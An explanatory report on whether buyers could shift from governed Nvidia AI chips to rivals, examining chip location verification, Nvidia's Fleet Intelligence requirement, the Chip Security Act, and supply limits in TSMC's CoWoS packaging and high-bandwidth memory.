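# Could AI Chip Buyers Leave Nvidia? Shared Packaging and Memory Supply as a Limit

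## What are governed Nvidia chips, and what would a buyer need to replace them?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells more of them than any other designer. Its main rivals are AMD, Google and Amazon, along with firms such as Broadcom that help large customers design their own chips. None of these companies owns the factories that make its accelerators. They depend largely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to produce the processors and join them to memory, and on three companies for the memory.

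In late 2026 Nvidia began attaching tracking conditions to some of its foreign sales. A governed chip is an accelerator that comes with features or conditions that let someone verify or restrict where it runs or what it does. If Nvidia's chips were governed and its rivals' chips were not, some buyers might want to leave Nvidia. How many rival chips could they get within months, and how many within a few years?

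### How a chip can prove where it is

Governance features vary widely in how much they require of the owner, from a simple inventory of who holds which chip to hardware that will not run without a licence. Location verification is one of the milder kinds.

GPS can't reliably verify a chip's location because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explained in 2025. The better-developed method measures delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends a signal to the chip, which returns a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the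 chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. A slow reply is weaker evidence that a chip has been moved, because network congestion also delays replies from chips in permitted locations.

The cost of location checks looks small. Transformer cited estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. A buyer who objected would probably do so because it didn't want the US government to know where its chips are, or because it feared that a channel for location checks could later carry commands.

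### Nvidia's measures of November 2026

In a press release of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. NVIDIA said the tool covered over 100,000 data centre GPUs and that its staff would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

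Fleet Intelligence began in 2025 as a way for customers to monitor large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program on its servers, which streams operating data to a cloud service. Fleet Intelligence also checks the integrity of each GPU cryptographically, according to a technical description by NVIDIA. The software only monitors the GPUs. Nvidia has stressed that it cannot act as a kill switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, so a smuggled chip would keep running after Nvidia had detected it.

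Nvidia did not set a start date for the requirement or explain how it would verify geography during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalty for customers that fail to comply. Nvidia might enforce the requirement by controlling preferred access to its chips. Earlier in November, it reportedly made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian firms that want official partner status, which brings such access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Preferred access is worth most when chips are short, so the scarcity that might stop a customer from leaving also makes it easier for Nvidia to impose the condition.

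Other measures from the same weeks go beyond tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reported that Nvidia had warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business, and that it had stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access. A Malaysian firm that cannot buy from Nvidia will look for another supplier whatever it thinks of location checks, so its switch would show the effect of export bans and would not be evidence that buyers are leaving governed chips.

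The Fleet Intelligence requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would put a duty of this kind into law. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Senator Tim Scott had agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Her unnamed sources described him as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

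The proposal has softened since its introduction. The original text, the US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year and a much wider choice of methods. These include delay-based checks, on-site audits, and periodic attestations by a company that keeps the chips under its own control. That version does not direct the Department to require a kill switch, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Eastland's sources spoke of only minimal changes in the final negotiations, but the defence bill's wording may still differ from the June text.

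Both versions define the covered products by export classification, mainly 3A090, which depends on a chip's computing performance, and neither singles out Nvidia. The accelerators that AMD, Google and Amazon ship today should therefore fall under the same duty as Nvidia's when they go abroad. Chips inside the United States are exempt, whoever designed them.

This limits how long the scenario could last. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the Commerce Department met its deadline, rivals' exported chips would need some security mechanism by about the end of 2027. Nvidia's chips would by then have been the only governed ones for roughly a year. The gap could be longer if Congress dropped the measure, the Department ran late, or Nvidia went further than the law requires.

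The Department could also apply the rule unevenly, since the June text lets the mechanisms vary by region and by party. An American company that runs its own chips in its own foreign data centres might satisfy the rule with attestations alone. This could help Google and Amazon, which operate most of the chips they design, but an American cloud company with Nvidia chips abroad could qualify in the same way. The lighter treatment would depend on who operates the chip, so a buyer would gain nothing by switching designers.

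The drafters anticipated that customers might buy from other suppliers. The Department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. The waiver concerns suppliers such as China's Huawei, which Transformer judged in 2025 to be far behind its American counterparts in quality and scale.

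Industry opposition has centred on whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might prove infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, also reported that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect. A buyer willing to accept a location check might well leave Nvidia over a licence check.

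### The argument in outline

The argument that buyers could not leave Nvidia quickly has three steps. Some buyers want chips without governance features. Rival designers need the same scarce packaging and memory as Nvidia. They therefore cannot supply those buyers quickly, however much the buyers would pay.

When a customer cancels an Nvidia order, a rival could use the packaging and memory meant for those chips to build the replacement. But those supplies become available only if Nvidia orders less of them, and it may not, because other customers may be waiting to take the cancelled chips.

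The objection works because the argument can confuse a limit on total accelerator production with a limit on how much of that production can shift from Nvidia to its rivals. Suppose that the packaging lines can turn out 100 accelerators a month, 60 for Nvidia and 40 for everyone else. The limit of 100 would still hold if the split were 50 and 50. To show that buyers are stuck with Nvidia, one has to show that the 40 cannot grow at the expense of the 60, which depends on contracts, queues and product designs as much as on factory capacity. Even a severe shortage of accelerators does not show that the split is fixed.

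### The parts of an accelerator and who makes them

What people call an AI chip is a package of several components, and a rival needs all of them before it can sell one.

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 contains two. TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. In 2025 Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs used TSMC's 4-nanometre-class production lines, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU used its 3-nanometre lines. A wafer slot that Nvidia gave up would therefore not necessarily suit a rival's design.

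Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies. Each stack is made of memory dies layered vertically, so data travels only a short distance to the processor. The B200 has eight stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all HBM.

The dies and the memory rest on an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring than any circuit board can carry. TSMC makes most interposers as part of CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), its method of joining logic and memory in one package. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as ASE and Amkor, do some of the packaging.

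The substrate, an organic board below the interposer, connects the package to the rest of the server. Specialist firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan make these boards.

A shortage of any one part limits output of the finished product. For example, if each accelerator needs eight memory stacks, a designer with 4,000 stacks and enough logic dies for 1,000 accelerators can ship only 500. The remaining dies stay in storage, and adding more would not increase shipments.

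Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 suggest that advanced packaging (CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were in short supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The packaging figure is stronger evidence of a shortage because it compares use with production capacity, though TSMC does not publish its capacity and Epoch AI had to rely on outside estimates. The memory figure is a share of the market's dollar value, so it shows who bought the memory but not whether factories could have made more.

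### Where a departing buyer could go

AMD is Nvidia's closest commercial substitute because it sells its Instinct GPUs to outside companies that install and run them. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), mainly for its own data centres, and rents them out through its cloud. Amazon does much the same with its Trainium chips. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek help companies develop custom ASICs, which are accelerators for one company's own use.

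The neoclouds that Nvidia's new condition affects have fewer practical options than the full list. A neocloud makes money by owning accelerators and renting them out. Renting capacity from Google or Amazon would make it a reseller for a competitor, and a custom chip makes sense only for a company with very large and predictable needs. AMD is therefore the natural first alternative. An AI developer that only wants computing time has more choice, provided that it can move its software off CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

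### Why time matters

In economics, elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. Substitution elasticity here means how strongly the ratio of rival chips to Nvidia chips responds when Nvidia chips become relatively more expensive or less attractive.

Home heating is a familiar example. Suppose the price of gas doubles and the price of electricity stays the same. In the first winter, a household with a gas boiler can do little except plug in an electric heater or two. When the boiler wears out a few years later, the household can replace it with a heat pump. It disliked the gas bill just as much in the first winter, but it was stuck with its boiler. And if every installer in town is booked until spring, even a household with the money ready has to wait.

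Many chip buyers would be in the same position as that last household. Over a few months, nearly everything that matters is fixed, including supply contracts, packaging lines, the designs already in production and the software customers have written. Over several years, contracts expire, manufacturers add lines and designers can adapt their products to the parts they can get, so substitution elasticity is usually larger over years than over months. But buyers can postpone purchases of durable goods such as chips, so Nvidia's sales might fall sharply at first even if no rival had a chip to offer.

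A shortage also makes the measure easy to misread. If AMD has sold all the chips it can make, the ratio of its chips to Nvidia's will barely change, however many customers want to switch. The extra demand will instead raise AMD's prices or lengthen its waiting list. Someone who saw only the sales figures might conclude that buyers were content with governed chips.

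## How does CoWoS packaging work, and who holds the capacity?

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, so a claim that Nvidia holds more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity refers to wafers, not accelerators. The number of accelerators per wafer depends on their size and on how many come through packaging without defects.

### From interposer to finished package

The name Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS) follows the order of assembly. The wafer is a disc 300 millimetres across that holds a grid of interposers and no processors. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* describes CoWoS as a "chip-last" process, meaning that TSMC builds the interposer before it attaches any dies.

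In the oldest version of CoWoS, TSMC etches the interposer's wiring into silicon. The connections are roughly a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) apart, according to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*. Vertical channels through the silicon carry power and signals to the underside. Machines then place finished logic dies on each interposer and join them to the wiring with microscopic solder bumps.

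The HBM stacks are mounted beside the logic dies in the same way. The memory maker must deliver them before packaging can start, so a late delivery leaves a packaging slot empty. The interposer can also come from another manufacturer, according to AnandTech's *3DFabric*. TSMC then fills the gaps with resin, saws the wafer into separate modules and solders each to its organic substrate. Final testing follows. Epoch AI assumes that a GPU spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing.

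Faults cost more the later they occur. At advanced production nodes, 15% to 50% of logic dies typically fail, but the manufacturer can find most of the bad ones before packaging and discard only those dies. When packaging fails, the manufacturer also loses the good dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already attached. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages made with the mature version of CoWoS are usable. At 97%, a run of 10,000 Nvidia B200s, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, would have 300 failures, which would destroy 600 logic dies and 2,400 HBM stacks.

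Large packages are harder to build because they tend to bend when heated, as silicon, resin and the organic board expand by different amounts. Morgan Stanley's analysts named interposer warping as a challenge for very large designs, according to LongPort's *Morgan Stanley*.

Testing also takes longer as chips become more complex. Blackwell reportedly needs three to four times as long on the test machines as Nvidia's older Hopper, and its successor Rubin could need seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Longer tests occupy equipment, so output can stall even when the packaging lines have room.

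### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

TSMC offers three versions of CoWoS, which differ in what the interposer is made of. CoWoS-S has a solid silicon interposer. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, it can reach about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the "reticle", the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, which are more flexible but have coarser wiring. CoWoS-L is a compromise, with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies need dense connections and cheaper material elsewhere. TSMC recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for interposers larger than 3.3 reticles and has made CoWoS-L in volume since 2024.

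For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Amazon's Trainium as using CoWoS-S, and Nvidia's Blackwell as using CoWoS-L. It lists none of the accelerators it tracks as using CoWoS-R. This division is changing. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper and research firm, listed AMD and Meta alongside Nvidia as users of CoWoS-L, and expected CoWoS-L to reach 75% of TSMC's CoWoS by the end of 2026.

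A packaging slot that Nvidia gave up might be the wrong type for a rival. The broker KGI wrote in *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (March 2026) that most of TSMC's new capacity was CoWoS-L, while CoWoS-S remained in short supply. It therefore expected MediaTek to gain less capacity in 2027 than Nvidia or Broadcom.

TSMC can convert lines from one version of CoWoS to another. When AMD and Broadcom gave up CoWoS-S capacity during an earlier period of weak demand, Nvidia was able to have it converted to CoWoS-L, according to a Morgan Stanley note reported by Wccftech. For rivals to take that capacity back, they would need designs that use CoWoS-L, or TSMC would have to convert the lines back to CoWoS-S.

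### How many accelerators fit on a wafer

A CoWoS-S interposer of the maximum size, 2,700 square millimetres, would measure about 52 millimetres on each side if it were square. A 300-millimetre wafer with an unusable rim of 3 millimetres has about 67,900 square millimetres of usable area. If the saw has to cut in straight lines, the wafer holds 16 of these interposers, in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. Dividing the usable area by the interposer's area gives a higher figure, 25, because it ignores the space lost when squares are cut from a circle. At a packaging yield of 97%, 16 interposers per wafer would give about 15.5 working accelerators, or 155,000 from 10,000 wafers.

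If the interposer grows to 5.5 reticles, or about 4,500 square millimetres, each side is 67 millimetres long and only nine fit on a wafer, in three rows of three. At the same yield, 10,000 wafers produce about 87,000 accelerators. To keep shipping 155,000, the designer would need almost 17,800 wafers, or 78% more.

TSMC already makes packages of this size. 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* reports that the company has 5.5-reticle CoWoS in volume production with a yield above 98%, and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, called the yield on its five-reticle packages "excellent" in October 2026.

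Real interposers are often rectangular, so actual counts differ from these, but industry-wide forecasts give similar figures. According to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, DIGITIMES expects shipments of 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC packages, and demand for 2.165 million TSMC CoWoS wafers. That is roughly ten TSMC-packaged accelerators per wafer. The true average should be a little higher, because some of the wafers will go to ordinary server processors.

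The same share of wafers can therefore yield very different shares of chips. If Nvidia gave up a wafer that would have held nine large packages, a rival with smaller interposers might get 16 accelerators from it, although each would probably do less computing. A designer's demand for TSMC's packaging capacity can also grow without it selling more chips, because a larger package takes up more of a wafer.

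### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 rests on the same conversion from chips to wafers, run in reverse:

wafers used = accelerators made ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI infers the number from their revenue and estimated prices. It then adds Nvidia's and AMD's unsold chips, which it infers from their inventories. For capacity, it uses outside estimates that TSMC's monthly output was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. Because packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, it compares 2025's chips with capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, which totals 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

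Because nearly every input is uncertain, Epoch AI gives each one a range, draws random values from those ranges many times, and reports the median result with a 90% confidence interval.

In a more detailed Epoch AI model that tracks each quarter separately, the four companies' share is slightly lower, at about 87%. Nvidia used 58.5% of the capacity (377,000 wafers), Google about 13% (81,000) and AMD 8.6% (55,000), which leaves about 7% for Amazon. The share is probably below the earlier "over 90%" partly because the two estimates cover different periods. Nvidia's share and wafer count imply a total of about 644,000 wafers, more than in the earlier calculation, because calendar 2025 includes more of the months after TSMC expanded.

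Packaging capacity appears to have been tightest at the start of 2025. The four designers used 98% of it in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC added lines. Memory became the tighter constraint in the second half of the year.

Epoch AI estimates that the four companies it studied used all but about 15% of CoWoS capacity in late 2025. It warns against treating the remainder as idle capacity that a rival could have booked, because the figure also includes estimation error and chips by designers outside the study, such as Meta and Microsoft. In the simulations, the chance that the four companies' demand exceeded total supply in 2025 was about zero, so the gap is probably real, but how much of it a rival could have used is unknown.

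Other analysts' figures are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated 52,000 wafers for AMD in 2025, against Epoch AI's 55,000. It estimated 96,000 for Broadcom, Google's main design partner, well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, but the Broadcom figure may include chips for other customers. SemiWiki's customer shares also match, but this is weaker support because Epoch AI took some of its capacity figures from SemiWiki. Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Amazon are probably too low because it could not observe the component stocks held by the two companies or their manufacturing partners.

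Advanced logic dies were relatively plentiful in 2025, but supply has since tightened. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X were all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected demand to push those lines past 100% of their effective capacity in the second half of the year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. A rival that obtained more packaging capacity in 2026 might therefore have had no extra dies to package.

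### How large CoWoS capacity was in 2026

On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", while welcoming Intel's competing packaging technology as a way to relieve the load. TSMC also said 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion would go to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

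TSMC's management had earlier said that advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025 and that it expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, finance chief Wendell Huang was promising to ensure enough CoWoS capacity for customers, but he gave no number.

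TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so all the monthly wafer counts come from analysts and the press, and they have risen with almost every revision. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage that year fairly unlikely. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 to at least 120,000–130,000, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). In mid-2026 the Japanese broker Mizuho raised its estimate from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) cited a Taiwanese estimate of 130,000 by the end of the year.

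The Tom's Hardware figure of just over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026, taken from the research firm TrendForce, seems to contradict these later estimates. It is most likely an average for the year. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 wafers a month in January to 130,000 in December, the average would be 100,000, close to the reported figure. This is an inference, because Tom's Hardware did not say whether the figure was an average.

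Confusing the December rate with the yearly average can cause a serious error. Multiplying the December rate of 130,000 wafers a month by twelve gives 1.56 million wafers for 2026, while the average gives 1.2 million. The difference of 360,000 is more than twice what analysts think AMD used in the whole year.

### Shares by customer in 2026 and 2027

Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That would be between 60% and 70% of a total of 1.2 to 1.3 million wafers.

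A lower figure for Nvidia, 595,000 wafers, also circulates and may be older. It would be 63% of the total implied by DIGITIMES' mid-2025 forecast, which was only about 945,000 wafers from TSMC's own lines in 2026. The two Nvidia figures differ by more than 200,000 wafers but suggest a similar share, so the gap may mostly reflect different assumptions about how fast TSMC would expand. Bookings can also differ from use, since a customer may cancel an order or lack the memory needed to use the capacity it booked.

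Analysts expect AMD's demand for CoWoS wafers to grow much faster than Nvidia's in 2027. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* cites estimates that AMD's demand could rise from about 130,000 wafers to 530,000, or from 9% of the total to 20%. The research firm Aletheia Capital expects AMD's demand to rise from 150,000 wafers to 470,000 and Nvidia's to grow by about 27%, according to 劉's *台積電明年營收能否破8兆 不只看輝達，更要看蘇姿丰*. Morgan Stanley also expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall, according to Yang's (2026) *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*.

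| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Wafers in 2027 | Estimate reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 800,000–850,000 booked | – | Zuhair |
| Nvidia | – | about 27% more than in 2026 | 劉 |
| Nvidia | – | 400,000 more than in 2026 | UDN |
| AMD | about 130,000 (9%) | about 530,000 (20%) | Digital Citizen |
| AMD | 150,000 | 470,000 | 劉 |
| Broadcom and MediaTek | – | 393,000 | UDN |
| All TSMC CoWoS customers | – | 2,165,000 | UDN |

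Google's TPUs account for much of the growth at Broadcom and MediaTek. These estimates do not show Amazon separately.

How far Nvidia's share would fall depends on which forecast of its growth is right. If Nvidia grows 27% from its 800,000 to 850,000 wafers in 2026, it would get a little over a million in 2027, or 47% to 50% of the TSMC total that DIGITIMES expects. If it instead gains the 400,000 wafers that DIGITIMES forecasts, its share would be 55% to 58%. Both calculations are rough because they combine figures from different analysts, but in both Nvidia gets more wafers than in 2026. AMD's larger share comes from new packaging lines, so it doesn't require any buyer to leave Nvidia.

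AMD's 20% also overstates what a departing Nvidia customer could buy. Part of AMD's growth comes from Venice, a server CPU that needs the same kind of packaging and cannot replace a GPU. Morgan Stanley attributes AMD's gain to demand for processors that run AI agents, and Digital Citizen names both Venice and the Instinct accelerators. None of these estimates divides AMD's wafers between the two. If half of the 400,000 extra wafers went to Venice, only 200,000 would be left for accelerators.

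Forecasts based on customers' stated demand should be reduced further. Wei told investors in July that he believed each customer's forecast but not their total, because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. KGI tries to avoid this problem by estimating what TSMC can supply and dividing that among customers. Its figures are better for judging what each company will receive, but they depend on a guess about how TSMC chooses between customers.

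### TSMC's lines and everyone else's

Some totals include wafers packaged by OSATs such as ASE and Amkor, which have their own processes similar to CoWoS. The estimate of a 20% share for AMD in 2027 seems to include them. That share is 530,000 wafers, which implies a total of about 2.65 million. DIGITIMES expects only 2.165 million at TSMC, but adding the 466,000 wafers of demand it expects at ASE and Amkor brings the total to 2.63 million.

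The OSATs started from a low base. DIGITIMES' 2027 forecast for them is 5.5 times the 2026 level, which implies only about 85,000 wafers in 2026. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor to reach 20,000.

Most of this growth comes from two server CPUs, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, so the OSATs' new lines will not produce many accelerators for buyers who want to leave Nvidia. They could still help indirectly, because every Venice or Vera processor that ASE packages frees capacity at TSMC that could go to an accelerator. But Nvidia's rivals have no special claim to that capacity, and Nvidia can use the OSATs too. DIGITIMES reported in mid-2025 that Amkor was already receiving Nvidia orders.

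## How is high-bandwidth memory made, and who has bought it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer than packaging in the second half of 2025, and the shortage has since worsened. By the end of October 2026, SK Hynix and Samsung had sold all the HBM they expected to make in 2027, and Micron had sold most of its own.

### From DRAM wafer to memory stack

DRAM is the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. HBM stores data in the same way but has far more connections, so it can move much more data at once. A stack of HBM3E, the main generation in 2025, has over 1,000 wires to the processor beside it, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). HBM needs an interposer because these wires are packed so densely.

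The memory maker starts with a wafer of DRAM dies and etches narrow holes into the silicon. It fills the holes with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that carry power and signals between layers. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away the back until the vias are exposed. Finally, it adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. The top die of each stack needs no vias and has bumps on one side only.

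Next, the maker stacks 8 or 12 of these dies on a base die, a logic chip that links the memory to the processor. A "12-high" stack contains 13 pieces of silicon. Up to HBM3E, the stack had to fit within 720 micrometres, so to add layers makers had to thin each die, which made the dies more likely to warp and break. The industry has since relaxed the limit to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer.

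The three makers use two methods to bond the layers. SK Hynix melts the solder in a whole batch of stacks at once and fills the gaps with resin in a single step. Samsung and Micron place a film between the layers, then heat and press each layer separately. Patel and colleagues consider SK Hynix's method much more productive and better at removing heat.

One bad bond can ruin a stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, an 8-high stack has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of having no bad bonds, and a 12-high stack has an 89% chance (0.99¹²). Real losses rise faster with height because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve. Even so, Patel and colleagues think the makers lose more to faults in the DRAM wafers than to stacking.

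### Why HBM takes more wafer area

The vias take up space that could hold memory cells. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while one of its DDR4 chips, an older type of ordinary DRAM, stores 0.296. Storing the same data in HBM3 therefore takes 1.85 times as much silicon, before any losses.

Micron says HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity of conventional DRAM for each bit, and that the ratio rises with each generation, according to remarks reported by S&P Global (2026). The gap between 1.85 and three probably exists because some dies and stacks are discarded and because newer conventional DRAM is denser than DDR4. Samsung also expects the ratio to rise, because its next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, as 이 reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 부족 2028년까지"*.

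By a rough calculation, a 300-millimetre DRAM wafer with 67,900 square millimetres of usable area would hold about 1,360 gigabytes at HBM3's density. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, so one wafer would supply fewer than five B300s, even if every die worked. The true figure will differ somewhat because the B300 uses the newer HBM3E. A CoWoS wafer carries roughly ten accelerators, so each accelerator probably uses a larger share of a DRAM wafer than of a CoWoS wafer.

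### HBM4 and custom base dies

Memory makers began shipping the HBM4 generation in volume in 2026. Samsung started in February and Micron in March, when it began supplying memory for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. By the third quarter, HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, and SK Hynix expected its HBM4 sales to overtake its HBM3E sales in the fourth quarter.

The largest change in how HBM is made is in the base die, which memory makers used to produce with their own memory processes. For HBM4, Samsung makes base dies on its 4-nanometre logic lines and SK Hynix has turned to TSMC for them, so base dies now compete with other chips for logic capacity. In April 2026, Samsung was looking for ways to expand its 4-nanometre supply, partly because of demand for HBM4 base dies, according to Seok (2026).

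A base die made on a logic process can also include functions that one customer requests. This customisation is only beginning. Micron plans to start producing an industry-standard version of HBM4E in 2027 and to offer customised versions later.

Custom base dies would make it harder to shift memory from one chip designer to another. A maker could in principle sell a standard stack to any designer that has approved it, but AMD could not use a stack whose base die was built for an Nvidia chip. The DRAM dies above the base die may well be the same for both companies. In that case, the maker could still redirect them to AMD before stacking if it had enough of AMD's base dies.

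### How qualification delays a change of supplier

Before a chip designer buys HBM in volume, it has to approve, or "qualify", the supplier's product by testing samples for speed, power use and heat inside its own package. If the samples fail, the supplier changes the design or the process and submits new ones. Designers have good reason to be strict, since Patel and colleagues describe HBM faults as the most common cause of GPU failures in data centres.

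Approval can extend to the machines on the production line. In autumn 2024 SK Hynix ordered bonding machines from Hanwha that were not yet qualified for the HBM it sold to Nvidia. Hanmi, its main supplier of these machines, responded in April 2025 by withdrawing its service engineers. Without them, SK Hynix might have had to stop shipping within months, and Samsung and Micron could not have quickly replaced the lost supply. SK Hynix placed another order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

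Samsung's experience with HBM3E shows how long approval can take. Samsung announced a 12-high version in February 2024, but press reports that Nvidia had approved it did not appear until September 2025, about 19 months later. The memory did not pass Nvidia's tests sooner even though Samsung had ample money and factories and Nvidia had strong reasons to want a third supplier during a shortage.

AMD was using Samsung's HBM3E in its MI350 accelerators before those reports appeared, so memory that fails one chip designer's tests may still be sold to another. If Nvidia bought less memory, a rival that had already approved the same product could use it soon, while a company designing its first chip might have to test it first.

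Samsung's 19 months may also be unusually long. Micron never sold standard HBM3, yet it became an important supplier with HBM3E. Samsung recovered with the next generation, HBM4, which it says it was the first to ship in volume. Each new generation gives suppliers another chance, but they have to go through the tests again.

### Market shares in 2026

Analysts disagree about which company now leads the HBM market. SK Hynix has almost half of it, according to data from the broker Nomura in a Reuters report cited by Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). But the research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

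The two estimates can hardly both be true of the same quarter, because if SK Hynix had almost half the market and Samsung had more, almost nothing would be left for Micron. But Micron had about a fifth. Its HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the whole market at $9.5 billion for the third calendar quarter of that year.

If Micron has kept that fifth, Nomura's figure leaves Samsung with about 30%. Bernstein's estimate would put Samsung above 40% and SK Hynix below 40%. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods, as Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled between the second and third quarters. Samsung says only that it has reached its goal of matching its share of the wider DRAM market. Micron's share for 2026 is the least certain of the three.

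### What the makers mean by "sold out"

SK Hynix made the broadest claim, describing its DRAM and HBM on 28 October as "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That claim counts volumes still under discussion as well as signed contracts. SK hynix (2026) stated in its results that its long-term agreements cover more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its position for 2027 is firmer because it has finished negotiating the volume and price of that year's HBM.

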